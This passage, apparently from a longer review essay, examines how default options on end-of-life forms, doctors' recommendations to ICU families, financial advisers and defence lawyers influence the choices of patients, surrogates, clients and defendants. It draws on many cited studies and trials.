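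With a blank form, these easily influenced patients would have split almost evenly between comfort and other answers. They may have had no preference and picked more or less at random. But the figures would look the same if half wanted comfort, half wanted longer life, and both groups gave way when the form favoured the opposite choice.

Some of the patients' answers seem unsettled. In the smaller trial, 77 percent of those given the comfort form chose comfort as their goal, but only 42 percent refused resuscitation, although the form had both answers already ticked. At least a third of this group, then, chose comfort over living longer but did not refuse resuscitation. They may have thought resuscitation was gentler or more successful than it is, or wanted comfort only once they were clearly dying.

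The influence of a default can also fade quickly. Kressel and Chapman (2007), in *The Default Effect in End-of-Life Medical Treatment Preferences*, found that defaults changed what students wrote in their living wills but not how they responded to medical scenarios soon afterwards. Kressel and Chapman think the students were constructing their answers from the information in front of them, though they may instead have returned to their real views after completing the form.

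Rubin, Buehler and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, tested whether reflection changes patients' answers. They asked 199 seriously ill hospital patients about several treatments. One group had to answer on instinct while keeping a five-digit number in mind. The other had to wait at least a minute and then explain each answer. The two groups accepted treatment about equally often (for example, 42 and 44 percent for a feeding tube). Those who deliberated were somewhat more likely to prefer a low-intensity approach overall (45 percent against 30), but the statistical evidence for the difference was weak.

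Rubin and colleagues also asked patients which states of health they considered as bad as death or worse. Deliberating did not make patients better at refusing treatments that would leave them in those states, which counts against the idea that a little thought would uncover a clear preference. But thinking about an imaginary scenario for a minute is very different from talking to a spouse for weeks. Researchers could learn more by giving patients a blank form twice, a month apart. Patients who gave the same answer both times would have a preference that a default could displace.

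### Should anyone tick the boxes in advance?

The best argument for a comfort default is that patients who write nothing already get a default that many of them don't want. Halpern and colleagues prefer careful conversations about a patient's values, with the future surrogate present, but they doubt that every patient has access to a clinician who is good at leading them. A better form could reach far more people. Halpern and colleagues would require that patients know there is a decision to make and can easily reject the default. They would also first require evidence that the default improves patients' outcomes, which the larger trial did not provide.

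Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, in *Making Better Decisions*, suggest that defaults may work best when strong clinical evidence favours one treatment for most people but patients should still have a choice. The choice between comfort and a longer life doesn't fit that description well, because it depends on what the patient values. A comfort-care default that suits the majority will also sway some of the minority, and a patient who wanted to live as long as possible could lose weeks of life. That patient would also have reason to wonder who benefits from the default, since hospitals and insurers may save money when patients choose less treatment.

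Critics also object to secrecy. The philosopher Luc Bovens, quoted by Loewenstein and colleagues, wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein and colleagues found that defaults still work when people are told about them, though less well. People were 17 percentage points more likely to choose comfort for a given treatment when the form favoured it, but only 10 points more likely if they had been warned about the default. Loewenstein and colleagues welcome this result because designers can be honest about defaults without making them useless. But if a default still sways people who know about it, telling them has not fully restored their control over the decision. Disclosure may have another benefit. Chew, Fridman and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving End-of-Life*, found that people became more interested in recording their own wishes when they learned that a default existed,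 partly because they disliked the threat to their freedom.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that the dispute is hard to settle because the right approach depends on why people keep the default. If they keep it for good reasons, such as sparing themselves a painful decision, the best default tends to be the one the fewest people need to reject. If they keep it by mistake, it may be better to make them choose.

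A form with nothing ticked asks everyone to choose, so it at least doesn't favour an answer as openly as a default does. It can also show which default is distorting people's choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 79 percent agreed to donate when they had to choose, close to the 82 percent who agreed when donating was the default. Only 42 percent agreed when the default was not to donate. For end-of-life care there is no such clear answer, because the blank form in Halpern's larger trial gave a result about midway between those of the two ticked forms. Patients returned the blank form about as often as the others, so having to choose didn't seem to put them off.

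A form with no option preselected still has to list one first, and Halpern's listed comfort first. If a patient marks nothing, the decision goes to their surrogate and doctors, and the hospital's usual preference for extending life may prevail. Some people also don't want to choose. On Loewenstein's forms, between 8 and 16 percent ticked a box that left the overall goal of their care to their surrogate and doctors. Such a box lets patients delegate the decision deliberately, which is different from leaving the form unmarked.

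## Recommendations to families in intensive care

Many patients reach intensive care without an advance directive that covers their situation. If the patient is unconscious or sedated, doctors ask the surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate has to answer as he would, even if she would want something else for him or for herself.

Scheunemann, Arnold and White (2012), in *The Facilitated Values History*, argue that doctors underestimate how hard it is for surrogates to work out what a patient would choose. A daughter may know that her father loves his garden and hates hospitals without knowing whether he would accept a month on a ventilator for a small chance of going home. She may mistake her own wishes for his, or feel that anyone close to death must be rescued. According to research they cite, surrogates choose differently from the patient in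 about a third of cases.

A doctor's recommendation may have more influence in intensive care than anywhere else in medicine. The family is frightened and may have met the doctor only days ago, and the outlook is often uncertain. *Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care* covers an interview study in which relatives often felt guilty or burdened even when they knew something of the patient's wishes, so it can be a relief if a doctor takes some of the responsibility. And unlike a patient who regrets agreeing to take tablets and can stop, a family can't reverse the withdrawal of life support after the patient has died.

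Hope and love may lead families to resist a doctor's recommendation, and families don't always believe the doctor's forecast. Fleming, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of shared decision-making in goals-of-care clinician-family meetings*, asked doctors and surrogates separately how likely a patient with a severe brain injury or similar illness was to leave hospital alive. Their estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points in 60 percent of cases.

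### Do families want a recommendation?

In *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?*, White, Evans and colleagues (2009) showed two videos to 169 surrogates of critically ill patients in San Francisco. In both, a doctor talks to a woman whose 72-year-old father has been in intensive care for three weeks with a stroke and failing lungs and kidneys. According to NEJM Clinician, he has about a 90 percent chance of dying in hospital and will not regain his independence if he survives. He once told his daughter that he wouldn't want this kind of life.

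Only the endings differed. ABC News' *End-of-Life Advice Not Always Welcome* describes one in which the doctor tells the daughter to make the choice that fits her father's values, which only she knows. In the other, the doctor says her father probably wouldn't want further attempts to keep him alive. Fifty-six percent of the surrogates preferred the ending with the recommendation, 42 percent preferred the one without, and 2 percent found them equally acceptable. The narrow majority surprised the researchers, according to Medical Xpress (2009).

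People on both sides gave the same kinds of reasons. They disagreed about whether a doctor should offer an opinion on a matter of life and death, and whether a recommendation would help or harm the family's decision-making and relationship with the doctor. They also disagreed about whether it would make the family more or less likely to regret the decision years later. White and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask each surrogate whether she wants a recommendation.

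Making a recommendation was fairly easy in this case because the father had already said what he wanted and the doctor agreed with him. A family that has to guess what the patient would want might welcome more help, or might be warier of a guess from a doctor they don't know. The ending without a recommendation also left the daughter to decide alone, which may have made the recommendation seem kinder. Some of the 56 percent who preferred the recommendation might instead have chosen a doctor who gave no opinion but helped her think about her father's wishes.

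Surrogates have clearer views about who should have the final say. *An empirical study of surrogates' preferred level of control* (Johnson, Bautista and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 230 surrogates of patients who were on ventilators and at high risk of death. Fifty-five percent wanted final control over whether to stop life support, 40 percent wanted to share it equally with the doctor, and 5 percent wanted the doctor to decide. They wanted much less control over which antibiotic to use. Most evidently distinguished technical questions from questions about the patient's values.

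Yet American Medical News (2010) reports that nearly all of these surrogates also wanted to hear the doctor's recommendation. The 42 percent who preferred the video without a recommendation were answering a different question, and it is easier to welcome a doctor's opinion in general than to watch a doctor advise a daughter to let her father die.

### How doctors use their influence

White, Malvar and colleagues (2010), in *Expanding the paradigm of the physician's role in surrogate decision-making*, listened to recordings of family meetings and identified four roles that doctors take. Some doctors give only the facts and options. Some also help the family work out what the patient would value, but don't give their own opinion. Others deliberate with the family and recommend an option. In the fourth role, the doctor makes the decision and informs the family. Scheunemann, Arnold and White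 cite these recordings as evidence that doctors often give families facts without asking about the patient's values or recommending a treatment.

Doctors differ just as much in what they report doing. Brush, Rasinski and colleagues (2012) surveyed American critical care physicians, and 608 replied. Twenty-two percent always gave surrogates a recommendation about limiting life support, and 11 percent rarely or never did. Eighty-seven percent considered giving one their duty, and 80 percent did not think that recommendations influence families unduly.

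The survey also described an imaginary family, whose details varied from doctor to doctor. When the surrogate wanted a recommendation and doctors agreed with her likely decision, 91 percent would give one. When she didn't want one, 29 percent would still give it if they agreed with her, and 44 percent would if they disagreed. So some doctors seem to use unwanted recommendations to change the family's mind. They must expect their recommendations to have some effect, though that isn't always undue influence, since the family may have misunderstood the patient's chances.

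A doctor can also steer a family without recommending anything. In interviews for *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions* (2026), doctors and other hospital staff described six approaches that doctors use to move families towards limiting treatment that probably won't help. Professional societies recommend some of these, including shared decision-making. But doctors also adjust their influence by changing what information they present or how they offer the choice.

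Recordings suggest that doctors' own opinions affect which options families hear about. Relias Media's *Physicians' Own Beliefs on Goals of Care Influence Presentation of Comfort Care* describes a study of 72 family meetings. Doctors presented comfort care in 40 of them. The only predictor of whether they did so was how strongly they believed that life support should stop. Among the doctors who presented comfort care, those who believed this more strongly also tended to mention more of its benefits.

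Some of this is good medicine, because a doctor who expects a patient to recover has little reason to bring up comfort care. But a doctor who believes life support should continue may also be judging that life with a severe disability is worth living. The patient might not share that judgment, and his daughter can't easily choose comfort care if nobody has mentioned it.

In some hospitals, the family's right to decide is in doubt. *The Complex Dynamics of Decision-Making at the End of Life*, a review, includes a survey of 179 American physicians in which only 32.3 percent thought they needed a surrogate's consent to stop treatment. In the Dutch recordings described in *How doctors actually (do not) involve families in decisions*, doctors in adult intensive care regularly told families that the decision was a medical one, and sometimes added that they didn't need the family's consent and wouldn't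 ask for it. They explained that the responsibility would be too great a burden for relatives, which may be true of the bereaved parents who felt worse after making such a decision themselves.

Practice varies even more across Europe. *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment* cites a large international study in which doctors discussed end-of-life decisions with the family in 95 percent of cases in northern Europe and 46 percent in southern Europe. If nobody consults the family, a lack of objections is not evidence that they agree.

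### How rarely the patient's values reach the decision

A surrogate is there to bring the patient's values into the decision. In *Clinician-Family Communication About Patients' Values and Preferences in Intensive Care Units*, Scheunemann, Ernecoff and colleagues (2019) used recorded meetings about nearly 250 patients to see how often this happens. Of the meetings where a decision about the goals of care came up, more than a quarter contained no discussion of what the patient valued. Participants worked out how those values applied to the decision in fewer than half, and clinicians explicitly based a recommendation on them in only about 8 percent.

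Even the first of those figures may be too high. Smith's *Many ICU talks with family fall short on shared decision-making* describes a commentary in which the physician Terri Fried pointed out that many remarks counted as values only described the patient's health before the illness. Knowing that a man used a walking frame doesn't tell a doctor whether he minded. Fried also thought that families and doctors may struggle to apply a general value to a particular treatment.

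The brain injury meetings studied by Fleming and colleagues look better by an overall count. Observers checked 72 of them for ten elements of shared decision-making, and the median meeting had seven. But they counted an element no matter who raised it, so if a relative burst out that the patient wouldn't want this, that counted as eliciting the patient's values. Only 47 percent of the meetings included any discussion of the family's role in the decision, and someone drew out the family's opinion about the treatment in only 33 percent.

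Meetings contained more of the ten elements when the doctor and the surrogate disagreed more about the patient's chances of survival. This may only be because disagreements take longer to discuss. But surrogates who accept the doctor's forecast may also get less help thinking about what the patient would want, even though they could still disagree with the doctor about whether the likely outcome is acceptable.

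Surrogates may have few chances to bring up what they want to discuss. In *Differences in Communication Priorities Between Clinicians and Families*, Panagopoulos, Botswick and colleagues found that clinicians made 65 percent of some 41,000 statements in the neurological meetings they analysed. In *Empathy from Clinicians in the Neurocritical Care Unit*, Lehrer, Quinlan and Muehlschlegel studied how clinicians responded to signs of distress in 30 meetings. Forty-seven percent of the responses left the family less room to continue, and the most common kind of response was more information or advice.

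More information may not help if the family can't follow it. *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* reports a survey of 325 surrogates and 351 physicians. Of the surrogates, 88 percent rated their own understanding as good or excellent, but 76 percent of the physicians rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. If the physicians are right, many surrogates will not ask for an explanation because they don't realise they need one.

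### A remark about other families

In *The Effect of Emotion and Physician Communication Behaviors*, Barnato and Arnold (2012) tested how much a doctor's wording affects surrogates. They recruited 256 people aged 35 or over who would be the surrogate for a parent or spouse, and asked them to imagine that this relative was on life support. In an interactive video meeting, an actor playing the doctor asked whether the hospital should attempt resuscitation if the relative's heart stopped. All participants heard that a patient in this condition would have a 10 percent chance of leaving hospital alive after resuscitation.

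The researchers randomly varied what else the doctor said. In one version, as Widera explains on the medical blog GeriPal, the doctor said that in her experience most other families chose not to resuscitate. The table shows how many participants chose resuscitation.

| What varied | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| What other families usually choose | Resuscitation: 64% | No resuscitation: 48% |
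| Name for the alternative | "Do not resuscitate": 61% | "Allow natural death": 49% |
| Whose decision it is | The surrogate's: 56% | The patient's: 56% |
| Doctor's response to emotion | No empathic remarks: 59% | Scripted empathic remarks: 53% |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last could be. Participants learned nothing about their own relative from the remark about other families or from the gentler name. The remark did carry some information, because a son who fears that refusing resuscitation is shameful learns from it that other people refuse too. But no group heard a neutral version, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one remark pushed people towards resuscitation, the other pushed them away, or both did.

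Describing the decision as the patient's made no difference. That is discouraging for doctors who hope such a reminder will get surrogates to consider the patient's wishes, although these participants may already have been considering them.

Barnato and Arnold also looked at whether the surrogates' choices matched what the parent or spouse would choose, and none of the variations had a detectable effect on how often they did. Suppose a remark moves 16 surrogates in 100 away from resuscitation and the number of matches stays the same. Then eight of the 16 have moved towards what their relative wanted and eight away from it. The remark changes how often surrogates choose resuscitation without making them better at judging who would want it. With only 256 participants, though, the researchers could have missed a modest improvement or decline.

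Real meetings provide weaker evidence. Ge, Goss and colleagues, in *Variability of Prognostic Communication in Critically Ill Neurologic Patients*, sorted 43 recorded meetings by how the clinician discussed the patient's outlook:

- **Advisory (42 percent):** the clinician gave the prognosis, then discussed the patient's values.
- **Informational (23 percent):** the clinician gave the prognosis and left it there.
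- **Authoritative (21 percent):** the clinician recommended treatment without discussing values.
- **Responsive (14 percent):** the clinician asked about values first, then gave the prognosis.

Families and doctors decided to withdraw life support for 41 percent of patients overall, and for 56 percent where the clinician took the advisory approach. After adjustment for other differences, the clinician's approach had no detectable link with withdrawal. Only about 18 meetings were advisory, so one different decision would change that 56 percent by more than five points. Clinicians may also choose their approach based on how ill the patient is. The Dutch researchers also found no relation between how doctors involved families and whether treatment continued, but neither study was designed to measure such an effect precisely.

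### Trust and the results of trials

Involving families seems to make them trust the doctor a little more. In *Association Between Shared Decision-Making During Family Meetings and Surrogates' Trust*, Lincoln, Buddadhumaruk and colleagues (2023) measured the trust of 369 surrogates before and after a family meeting, on a scale from 5 to 25. Trust rose by 0.91 points on average. They also recorded whether the doctor explained the surrogate's role, offered emotional support, checked understanding and asked about the patient's values. Each of these was associated with a further 0.37 points.

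Johnson and colleagues had found that surrogates who trusted the doctor less wanted more control. Together, the two results suggest that a doctor who involves the family may gain more influence over them. That is reasonable if the doctor uses what the family says about the patient. But Lincoln and colleagues measured whether doctors asked about values, and the 2019 recordings suggest that doctors seldom explicitly base a recommendation on the answer. A family could come to trust a doctor for asking, then accept advice that would have been the same whatever they had said.

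Efforts to improve these decisions have had disappointing results. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials, found no detectable effect on deaths, on surrogates' anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress, or on the quality of decisions and communication. Patients who died spent slightly less time in intensive care, but Wang and colleagues doubt the difference matters in practice.

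The trials tested very different things, including decision aids, structured family meetings and palliative care consultations, and the doctors may have kept recommending much the same treatments as before. Death rates are also a poor measure of success. If better conversations led some families to stop treatment and others to continue it, each in line with the patient's wishes, the total number of deaths might not change. To find out whether the decisions matched those wishes, researchers would need a record of what each patient wanted before falling ill.

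### What a recommendation based on values requires

Scheunemann, Arnold and White believe that doctors should recommend a treatment based on the patient's values. They think the claim that doctors can stay neutral is untenable. Barnato and Arnold's experiment supports them, since a doctor has to name the alternative to resuscitation, and the name affects the choice. A surrogate given the facts without a recommendation may also choose badly because she is overwhelmed or thinks that stopping treatment is wrong or illegal.

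This is a good argument against pretending to be neutral, but it doesn't justify every recommendation. Surrogates generally know much more about the patient's values than doctors do. A doctor who recommends a treatment without asking about those values may replace the daughter's imperfect guess with a worse one.

As in any shared decision, the doctor must first make clear that there is a choice. Fried advises describing how each option would probably affect the patient's life, including whether he could think clearly or live at home, because families need this more than a description of the treatment. The doctor should mention comfort care whenever it is a reasonable option, whether or not the doctor favours it.

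Then the doctor has to learn about the patient. Scheunemann, Arnold and White suggest asking the family what the patient was like, what he worried about as he became ill, and which of his values would matter most if they conflicted. The doctor should sum up the answers and ask whether anything is missing. In their example, a man cared about looking after himself and about his work as an editor. He would never want to live in a nursing home, but he would accept life support for a while if he had a reasonable chance of returning to work.

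Doctors should explain the reasoning behind their recommendations. A doctor might propose two weeks on the ventilator for the editor, explaining that he would accept machines to get back to his old life but would not want to live on them. His sister can check that reasoning without any medical training. If she thinks he would put up with a nursing home as long as he could still read, she can correct the doctor's understanding of him, which is easier than challenging the medical advice. The doctor must then be willing to change the recommendation.

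More riskily, they advise doctors to reassure worried families that stopping life support is common when it can't achieve the patient's goals. This corrects a mistake if the family thought stopping was forbidden, but it closely resembles the remark about other families used in the experiment, on which Arnold also worked. A doctor could first ask whether the family has any such worry, and offer the reassurance only if they do.

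Some surrogates will still prefer not to hear what the doctor would do. The doctor can instead describe two imaginary patients, one who would stay on the ventilator and one who would choose comfort care. A daughter can then say which of them is more like her father. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues suggest a similar approach for parents of very premature babies.

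## Clients of lawyers and financial advisers

Patients are often ill or frightened, and many will need the same doctor again, which could explain much of their deference. People with savings to invest are usually under less pressure. They can think for weeks, sell an investment they dislike, and find another adviser. If they also end up with whatever their adviser favours, the pattern isn't limited to medicine.

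### Predicting a portfolio from the client or the adviser

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) examined records from four large Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. It looked at each client's risky share, the proportion of the portfolio held in company shares. Shares tend to earn more than bonds over long periods but can fall sharply. The decision is what medicine calls preference-sensitive, because the right proportion depends on when the client needs the money and how much he minds losses.

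The institutions had recorded much of what an adviser would need to know, including each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income and financial knowledge. The researchers compared how well those characteristics predicted the risky share with how well the adviser's identity alone predicted it. They measured each prediction by how much of the variation between clients it explained, from 0 percent for a useless prediction to 100 percent for a perfect one.

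| Information used | Variation in risky share explained |
|---|---|
| Client's characteristics | 12% |
| Adviser's identity | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

Advisers did respond to their clients' risk tolerance. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40 percent of their portfolios in shares on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80 percent. But two clients who gave the same answers could hold very different portfolios. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the risky share of a client's portfolio by 20 percentage points. Advisers had even more influence on how clients divided their investments between Canadian and foreign shares. Client characteristics explained 4 percent of that variation, and advisers explained another 24 percent.

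Cautious people may simply choose cautious advisers. To test this, Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. The clients' portfolios became less like those of the old adviser's other clients and more like those of the new adviser's, although the clients had presumably not changed much.

The 12 percent in the table covers only client differences that the institutions recorded, so it doesn't measure how much say clients have. In an earlier draft with the same title, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) allowed for any lasting difference between the clients who switched, recorded or not. Those differences explained 30 percent of the variation in risky share, and adding the advisers raised the figure to 45 percent. So clients differ in ways that the forms miss, but the adviser still matters a great deal.

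None of this shows that clients disagreed with their portfolios. Many people reasonably hire an adviser because they don't want to think about investments, but they probably expect the adviser to choose something that suits them. For advisers who kept their own investments at the firm, the share of the adviser's own portfolio in risky assets was the best predictor of the client's share.

Clients did gain something from advice. In 2001, new licensing rules made advisers scarcer everywhere in Canada except Quebec. Using Quebec as a comparison, the researchers estimated that having an adviser raised a household's share of risky assets by about 30 percentage points. If such assets earn an extra 6 percent a year, that is worth 1.8 percent of the portfolio annually. But according to the published paper, an advised portfolio costs 2.5 percent a year, 1.5 points more than a fund that automatically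 shifts from shares to bonds as the investor ages, so most of the gain went to fees.

### Advisers who took their own advice

Many advisers earn commission on the funds they sell, so they may recommend expensive funds for the money. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* by examining what advisers bought for themselves, using records for more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013.

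The advisers made the same mistakes with their own savings. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive, actively managed ones. Annual fund expenses averaged 2.44 percent in their own portfolios and 2.35 percent in their clients'. After costs, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable passive investments. Advisers kept holding expensive portfolios after they left the industry and no longer had clients to impress.

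This makes it unlikely that most of them knowingly sold poor funds. Unlike many doctors, these advisers mostly made the same choices for themselves that they recommended to clients, so asking an adviser what he would do would not have helped a client.

Commissions may still do harm. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), a draft of the same research, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. A firm that depends on commissions may also attract and train people who believe in expensive funds. In *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025) found signs of self-interest in data on 27,000 meetings at a large German bank. Advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's expensive in-house funds to women than to men and less likely to offer women a discount on sales fees, apparently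 because they assumed women knew less about finance. An adviser who sincerely thought those funds were best would have had little reason to treat men and women differently.

In the German data, clients carried out 61.8 percent of 34,895 recommendations within 30 days, according to Bucher-Koenen and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix*. That is well below the 85 percent concordance at the veterans' prostate clinics. But advisers had initiated 73 percent of the meetings, so many clients had not come with a problem to solve, and some may have followed the advice later. Clients who got a discount on the sales fee were about 11 percentage points more likely to follow the advice, though some may have bargained for the discount because they already wanted to buy.

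### Free advice that hardly anyone took

*Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011) describes an offer of free advice that one of Germany's largest brokerages made to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers in 2009. The recommendations came from a computer program that improved diversification and did not favour products with high commissions. Following the advice would have reduced German shares from an average of 52 percent of the customers' portfolios to 31 percent.

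*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reported that only about 5 percent of customers accepted the offer, and that customers who had done worst in the past were less likely to accept. Most who accepted followed none of the recommendations, and more than a third acted against them, buying securities the program had not recommended and selling ones it had recommended keeping.

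So people don't automatically follow expert advice, even when it is good and free. Effort is part of the explanation, since following the advice fully meant replacing three quarters of the portfolio, but these customers had already been replacing 70 percent of their portfolios every year. A better explanation may be that they had opinions from picking their own investments. The calorie experiments showed that people with grounds for their own view tend to discount advice. The Canadian clients had also chosen to have an adviser, whereas the brokerage had approached these customers unasked.

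### What a lawyer's client decides

Lawyers' clients have more clearly defined rights than savers do. Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision whether to settle a civil case. In a criminal case, the client decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial, and whether to testify. Lawyers have more say over how to pursue the client's aims, including which witnesses to call.

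In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant has the right to maintain his innocence at trial, even if his lawyer thinks this unwise. Robert McCoy, charged with three murders, insisted he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy had killed the victims, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The jury sentenced him to death anyway, and the Court ordered a new trial.

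But lawyers can also persuade a client to accept something he has resisted. *Investigating Predictors of True and False Guilty Pleas* (Henderson and Levett, 2018) recounts the case of Danial Williams, whom police in Virginia arrested for rape and murder in 1997. DNA evidence excluded him and he was reluctant to plead guilty, but his lawyers told him that a plea might be his best chance of avoiding the death penalty. He later said that they had pushed him hard and that he "pretty much gave up." Unlike McCoy's lawyer, who violated the Constitution by taking a decision away from his client, Williams's lawyers left the decision to him, but he followed their advice and pleaded guilty. He received an official pardon in 2017.

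The courts do require competent advice. As Henderson and Levett explain, the Supreme Court has held that lawyers fail their clients if they don't mention a plea offer, don't warn that a guilty plea could lead to deportation, or get the law wrong. Like a doctor's duty to disclose material risks, these duties leave the professional free to recommend a choice.

### Advice to plead guilty

Between 90 and 95 percent of American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas. Conversations between defendants and their lawyers are confidential, so researchers rarely observe the advice and have to simulate it.

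Henderson and Levett tested the effect of an advocate's advice on 199 students who believed they were in real trouble. Each student took a difficult quiz beside another student who was secretly working for the researchers. In the guilty groups, this accomplice asked for answers during a part they were supposed to do alone, and the researchers kept only the students who helped. The experimenter then accused both of cheating. The student could contest the accusation at a hearing, or admit to cheating and accept a punishment of no credit for taking part and four weekend sessions of an ethics class. Before deciding, most spoke by telephone to a supposed student advocate, whose advice the researchers varied.

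| Advocate's advice | Innocent students who pleaded guilty | Guilty students who pleaded guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the hearing | 4% | 64% |
| No recommendation, both options explained | 47% | 55% |
| Accept the punishment | 58% | 91% |

Among innocent students, 35 percent pleaded guilty with no advocate, 58 percent with advice to accept, and 4 percent with advice to fight. The rise to 58 percent could be chance, but the fall to 4 percent probably isn't, so the clearest effect of the advice was to protect innocent students from pleading guilty.

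If a plea is a good proposal for the guilty and a bad one for the innocent, the gap between their plea rates in the table also measures discrimination. The gap was 60 percentage points when the advocate advised a hearing, 33 when she advised a plea, and 8 when she explained both options and recommended neither. These figures are rough, because each group had only about 25 students, and a guilty student could sensibly risk a hearing. Still, the neutral explanation did not obviously do what supporters of the informed model would hope, which is to help students make the choice that fitted their own case.

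The advocate gave reasons as well as a recommendation, calling the offer good or bad, so some students may have been persuaded. But the advice did not detectably change students' estimates of how likely the committee was to find them guilty. They may have followed the advice without changing their view of the case, though the evidence for this is weak because the researchers asked for the estimates only after telling students that the accusation was fake.

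Henderson, Sutherland and Wilford (2023), in *Reject the Offer*, ran two computer simulations, in which 106 and 282 people played innocent or guilty defendants. The larger study measured their willingness to plead guilty before and after the lawyer's advice. Advice to reject the plea offer moved people more than advice to accept it, mainly because it changed the minds of those inclined to plead guilty. They note that in earlier experiments with written cases, about 20 percent of innocent and 75 percent of guilty participants pleaded guilty. The higher rate of guilty pleas among innocent students in the staged accusation suggests that people give in more easily when the threat seems real.

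Lawyers' advice often starts from a calculation that Burke, Wilford and Yang (2025), in *Understanding Attorneys' Plea Advice*, set out:

decision weight = (probability of conviction × trial sentence) − plea sentence

A positive result favours the plea. With a 40 percent chance of conviction, a 10-year sentence at trial and an offer of 2 years, the result is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so the defendant should accept. In this basic version, his guilt matters only if it affects his chance of conviction. An innocent man might consider a false confession much worse than 2 years in prison, and his lawyer can't know how much worse unless she asks him. When Burke and colleagues gave 403 practising lawyers an invented case, the lawyers wanted shorter plea sentences for innocent clients, but they were also more willing to recommend a plea when the threatened sentence was longer. According to research that Henderson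 and Levett cite, lawyers tend to recommend a plea even against the client's wishes when the evidence is strong.

### Injured clients who pressed their lawyers

Rosenthal (1974), in *Lawyer and Client: Who's in Charge?*, studied about 60 people in New York who had made personal injury claims. He compared what they received with what a panel of experts thought their claims were worth. Clients who took an active part, for instance by demanding attention or getting a second opinion, tended to do better than those who left everything to the lawyer.

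The usual fee arrangement may explain why. Suppose a lawyer takes a third of whatever the client wins. The insurer offers $30,000, and another 60 hours of work would raise this to $36,000. The client would gain $4,000, while the lawyer would gain $2,000, or about $33 an hour. The lawyer therefore has good reason to recommend settling now, which is harder to do when the client keeps asking questions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who checks more can discourage the agent because the principal may overrule what the agent finds, but this client is demanding more effort instead.

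Rosenthal did not assign clients to be active or passive, so the active ones may have been better educated or more persuasive witnesses. The study is also small and half a century old.

### Who discovers a mistake and who pays for it

People might be expected to defer most when they can't check the advice. The table compares four decisions on that basis.

| Decision | When the result appears | What remains unknown | Who pays for bad advice |
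|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate treatment | Over months and years | How another treatment would have turned out | The patient |
| Investments | With every statement | How much was luck | The client |
| Plea offer | At sentencing | What a jury would have decided | The defendant |
| Injury settlement | When the insurer pays | What more work would have won | Mostly the client |

Investors have the best chance of checking the advice they get, because they can compare their returns with those of a cheap index fund. But luck can hide poor advice for a long time. If a portfolio trails the index fund by 3 percentage points a year on average, and the gap typically varies by 6 points from year to year, it takes about 16 years to distinguish the shortfall clearly from chance. Investors can see fees much sooner, yet the Canadian advisers paid high fees themselves. Evidently, being able to check the result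 isn't enough if the client and the adviser share a mistaken belief.

Doctors and defence lawyers see many cases, so they can learn how often a treatment causes incontinence or how often juries convict on similar evidence, while patients and defendants usually see only their own case. A defendant knows whether he did it, which his lawyer may not, but many students pleaded guilty to cheating even though they knew they were innocent.

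The experts rarely bear much of the loss. The Canadian advisers had no fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first, and an injury lawyer who settles for too little loses only a share of the difference. Professional pride and the threat of a lawsuit may partly make up for this, probably more in medicine than in retail finance.

Like defendants and patients, the brokerage customers who ignored good advice would have suffered from their mistakes. But they could refuse the advice by doing nothing, without any alarming consequence, whereas a defendant who ignores a plea offer faces a trial and a cancer patient who ignores his urologist still has the disease.

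## What makes the lay party's judgment count for more

Researchers have tried to give patients more influence over their treatment by informing them before the visit, changing the conversation itself, bringing in a second adviser, or retraining a whole hospital. They have measured success by what patients know, how satisfied they are, how the visit looks to an observer, or which treatment patients have. Patients can know more or have a better conversation without gaining any control. Even a change in treatment isn't enough evidence, because a remedy might push everyone towards the same option. If patients have gained influence, their treatment should depend more on what each of them values.

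### Decision aids before the visit

Decision aids have by far the most evidence behind them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 209 randomised trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge by 11.9 points out of 100 and made people almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They also cut the share of people who left the decision to the clinician by 28 percent.

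Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* found that people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. The reviewers are only moderately confident of this, because just 21 of the 209 trials measured it.

Better knowledge could produce some of that increase without changing anyone's treatment. Suppose a trial counts a success only when a patient is well informed and has the treatment she prefers, and that these two things are unrelated. If 70 percent have the treatment they prefer with or without an aid, and the aid raises the share who are well informed from 40 to 70 percent, successes rise from 28 to 49 percent, a 1.75-fold increase.

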